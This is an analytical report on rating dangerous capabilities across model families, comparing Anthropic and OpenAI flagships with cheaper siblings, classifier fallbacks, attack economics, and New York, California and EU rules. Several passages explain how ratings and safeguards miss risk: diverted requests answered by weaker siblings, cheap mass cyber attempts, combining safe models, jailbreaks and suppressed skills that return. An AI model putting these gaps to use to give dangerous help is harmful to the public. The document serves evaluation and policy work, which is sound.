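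Skipping the study for a sibling model is reasonable if the flagship has recently had it, the sibling is clearly behind on tests that can still separate strong models, and the sibling's protections and access rules are at least as strict as the flagship's. The study would then take up specialists' time and probably confirm what the developer already knew. Skipping it may also be reasonable if the sibling gets the protections for the higher threshold anyway. Anthropic similarly argues that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the necessary protections are in place.

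Haiku 4.5 meets only some of these conditions. It scored well below the larger models on the second virology task, with 0.17 to Opus 4.1's 0.67. But it also received weaker protections, and a human study could have helped to justify using weaker ones.

The case for skipping the study is weaker for Opus 5 in biology, because the model was on general sale and scored about the same as Mythos 5 on automated tests.

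### Opus 5 under each rule

Opus 5 gets the same verdict on known weapons under all the rules. It scored 0.802 and 0.872 on the two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Anthropic treats it as having crossed the known-weapons threshold. The verdicts on novel weapons differ, as the table shows. The verdicts for the rules that Anthropic didn't use are inferences from its published results.

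| Rule | Verdict on novel weapons | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate the model on its own tests | Unsettled | Opus 5 passed the marks for notable skill on both automated tests, but Anthropic considers such tests insufficient by themselves |
| Give the family one rating | The same as Mythos 5, with the same protections | The rule doesn't depend on differences between the models |
| Compare it with Mythos 5 | Below the threshold, and weaker than Mythos 5 | Opus 5 did worse on long projects |
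| Cover all models in one report | No increase in the family's greatest skill, but wider access to a similar level | Opus 5 is cheaper than Mythos 5 and on general sale |

Anthropic followed the comparison rule and gave Opus 5 the same level of biological protections as the older Opus 4.8. A shared rating would have been a reason to give it protections like Fable 5's, which diverted most biology requests at launch. The choice of rule therefore affected what the public could ask Opus 5 to do.

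Anthropic was more cautious in cybersecurity than in biology, even though Opus 5 was further behind Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. It gave Opus 5 cybersecurity safeguards much like Fable 5's because the model approached Mythos 5's skills in some cases. In biology, where the two models' automated scores were almost tied, Opus 5 kept the older level of protection. Test scores alone don't explain this difference, but it may be justified because blocking harmless biology questions also has drawbacks.

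The strongest evidence for rating Opus 5 lower in biology was the protein-design project, which had only three runs, and the two Opus 5 runs used different effort settings. With so little evidence, the shared rating would have been a safer default. Anthropic could have lowered Opus 5's rating if a larger study had found a difference between the models.

### What single-model ratings miss

When a classifier hands risky requests to a sibling, the danger depends on both models. Let b be the share of risky requests handed over, p the chance that the flagship gives dangerous help with a request it keeps, and q the chance that the sibling does so with a request it receives. The overall rate is

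(1 − b) × p + b × q

Suppose b is 95%, p is 1% and q is 10%. The overall rate is then 9.55%, and almost all of the dangerous answers come from the sibling. The flagship's own rate of 1% would greatly understate the product's risk. An evaluator should measure q on the requests that the classifier diverts, because these are likely to be riskier than an ordinary sample. The formula counts all dangerous answers equally, so the evaluator also has to consider how useful each model's help would be.

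The same name can also refer to different models in different products. After the August update, ChatGPT used new versions of Sol and Luna, but OpenAI kept the July versions in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. A rating for "Sol" therefore needs a release month as well as a generation number.

Ratings also don't show how many runs an attacker can afford. Anthropic recommended Haiku 4.5 for work in which many copies run in parallel. Anthropic's cyber tests gave each model 30 attempts at a hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of 32 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 22. But an attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with Haiku 4.5, which is cheaper.

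The cheaper model has an even greater advantage when there are many targets. Suppose someone has $10,000 to spend on attacking small businesses. The flagship costs $25 per business and succeeds 20% of the time, while the sibling costs $1 and succeeds 2% of the time. The money pays for 400 attempts with the flagship, which produce about 80 break-ins, or 10,000 attempts with the sibling, which produce about 200. These success rates are invented, but the 25-to-1 price ratio is the same as that between Sol and Luna after OpenAI's July price cut. Attempts on different businesses are also more independent than repeated attempts on one.

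OpenAI designs its safeguards partly to stop small groups with little money from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. It also looks for patterns across an account, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, and may then review the account or act against it. This monitoring could be effective against cheap mass attacks, but the High rating doesn't show how well it works for Luna.

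*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that attackers can also combine models to do harm, even when each model is safe by itself. To test whether a combination adds risk, an evaluator could give comparable groups of testers the sibling alone, the flagship alone or both, with the usual safeguards on and the same total budget for each group. If the testers with both models do much better than the other two groups, the individual ratings understate the family's risk.

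### Derived models in law

As first written, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act explicitly covered distilled models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that a model counted as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from an existing one. Before that text took effect, the legislature repealed and replaced it through an amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the new text omits the distillation clause.

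The new definition's only threshold is computing power. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model.

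A distilled sibling is therefore covered only if its own total is high enough, which may depend on the weights it starts from. Suppose a developer trained its flagship with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If it makes a sibling by fine-tuning a copy of the flagship with another 10²⁴ operations, the total is 5.01 × 10²⁶ and the law covers the sibling. If it instead distils the flagship into fresh weights with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the law probably doesn't cover the sibling, even if its cyber skills are the same as the fine-tuned one's. The definition doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher or produce its answers. A regulator might argue for counting some of it, but that is harder to argue because the distillation clause was deleted.

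California's SB 53 has the same compute threshold and also counts later training. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the law. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

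SB 53 leaves large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, and New York's amended law does the same. This flexibility is useful because lawmakers can't predict every kind of modification, but it lets a developer set a high threshold for publishing a new assessment. Neither law specifies whether loosening a classifier counts as modifying the model.

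The two laws are of limited help in checking a developer's claim to have removed a sibling's dangerous skills. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But they define catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so a false claim about a distilled sibling below the compute threshold would probably fall outside the prohibition. The definition also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. When someone uses a flagship together with a small sibling, it may therefore matter legally how much the flagship contributed.

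The argument for a distillation clause is that a sibling's training compute doesn't reflect what it learned from a more expensive teacher. The argument against is that distillation is hard to verify, because developers often don't disclose it. The clause would also miss an equally dangerous small model trained independently. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk and that further laws may be necessary. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, taking into account whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

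The European Union allows a company to rely on its assessment of a similar model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip this evaluation if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the test for similarity. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that signatories don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

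This exemption could save a lot of unnecessary testing, since many smaller models are less dangerous than a flagship that outsiders have already evaluated. But a sibling whose skill is only hidden may also score well below the flagship and seem safer than it is. A company that relies on the exemption for a suppressed sibling should therefore show test results with the safeguards off. If it claims to have reduced the skill in the weights, it should also show results from a relearning test.

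### What to record and when to retest

A family-level assessment should contain at least the following:

- every model version in use, the products that run it, and its relation to the flagship, including "not disclosed" where that is the answer
- which tests the developer ran on each model and which conclusions it carried over from another, with the date, effort setting, scaffold and safeguards
- the safeguards on each model, and evidence that they work on that model
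- where blocked requests go, and how the fallback model handles them
- the cost of a successful result on important offensive tasks, and the results of any tests with several models
- who can use each model, and whether they can fine-tune it or download its weights
- a relearning test, with a comparison model, for any skill that the developer claims to have removed

Combined figures can hide differences between models in the same family. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system detected 94.8% of the risky biology examples in its tests and 80.6% of the cyber ones, but it doesn't give separate figures for Sol, Terra and Luna. Luna lacks the activation classifiers that run on the other two, so an evaluator can't assume that the combined rates apply to it.

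A new assessment shouldn't have to wait for a new model name. The table gives the main changes that should trigger a retest.

| Change | Example from 2026 | What to retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New weights under an existing name | The August versions of Sol and Luna | Skills and safeguards |
| More effort, longer runs or better tools | The effort slider for Sol in ChatGPT | Skills at the new maximum |
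| Looser safeguards | Changes to Fable 5's biology classifiers | Resistance to jailbreaks |
| A different fallback model | Opus 5 as a biology fallback for Fable 5.1 | The fallback's answers to diverted requests |
| A large price cut | Luna's output price falling from $6 to $1.20 | Cost per success and the effect of more attempts |
| A serious jailbreak | Amazon's report on Fable 5 | The same technique on every sibling |
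| A new flagship | Mythos 5.2 | The comparison with each sibling, and any combined use |
| Access to fine-tuning or weights | None of the changes described here | How fast suppressed skills return |

OpenAI's August update is an example of the first kind of retest. OpenAI evaluated the new versions of Sol and Luna, rated both High again in cybersecurity and biology, and kept the same safeguards. A price cut is easier to overlook because it doesn't change the model, but Luna's price cut gave customers five times as many attempts for the same money.

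Evaluators should also set a time limit, because better scaffolds and prompting methods can accumulate unannounced. The six months in Anthropic's 2025 policy is a reasonable starting point but may be too long, because the jump in exploitation skill from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 took only about two months.
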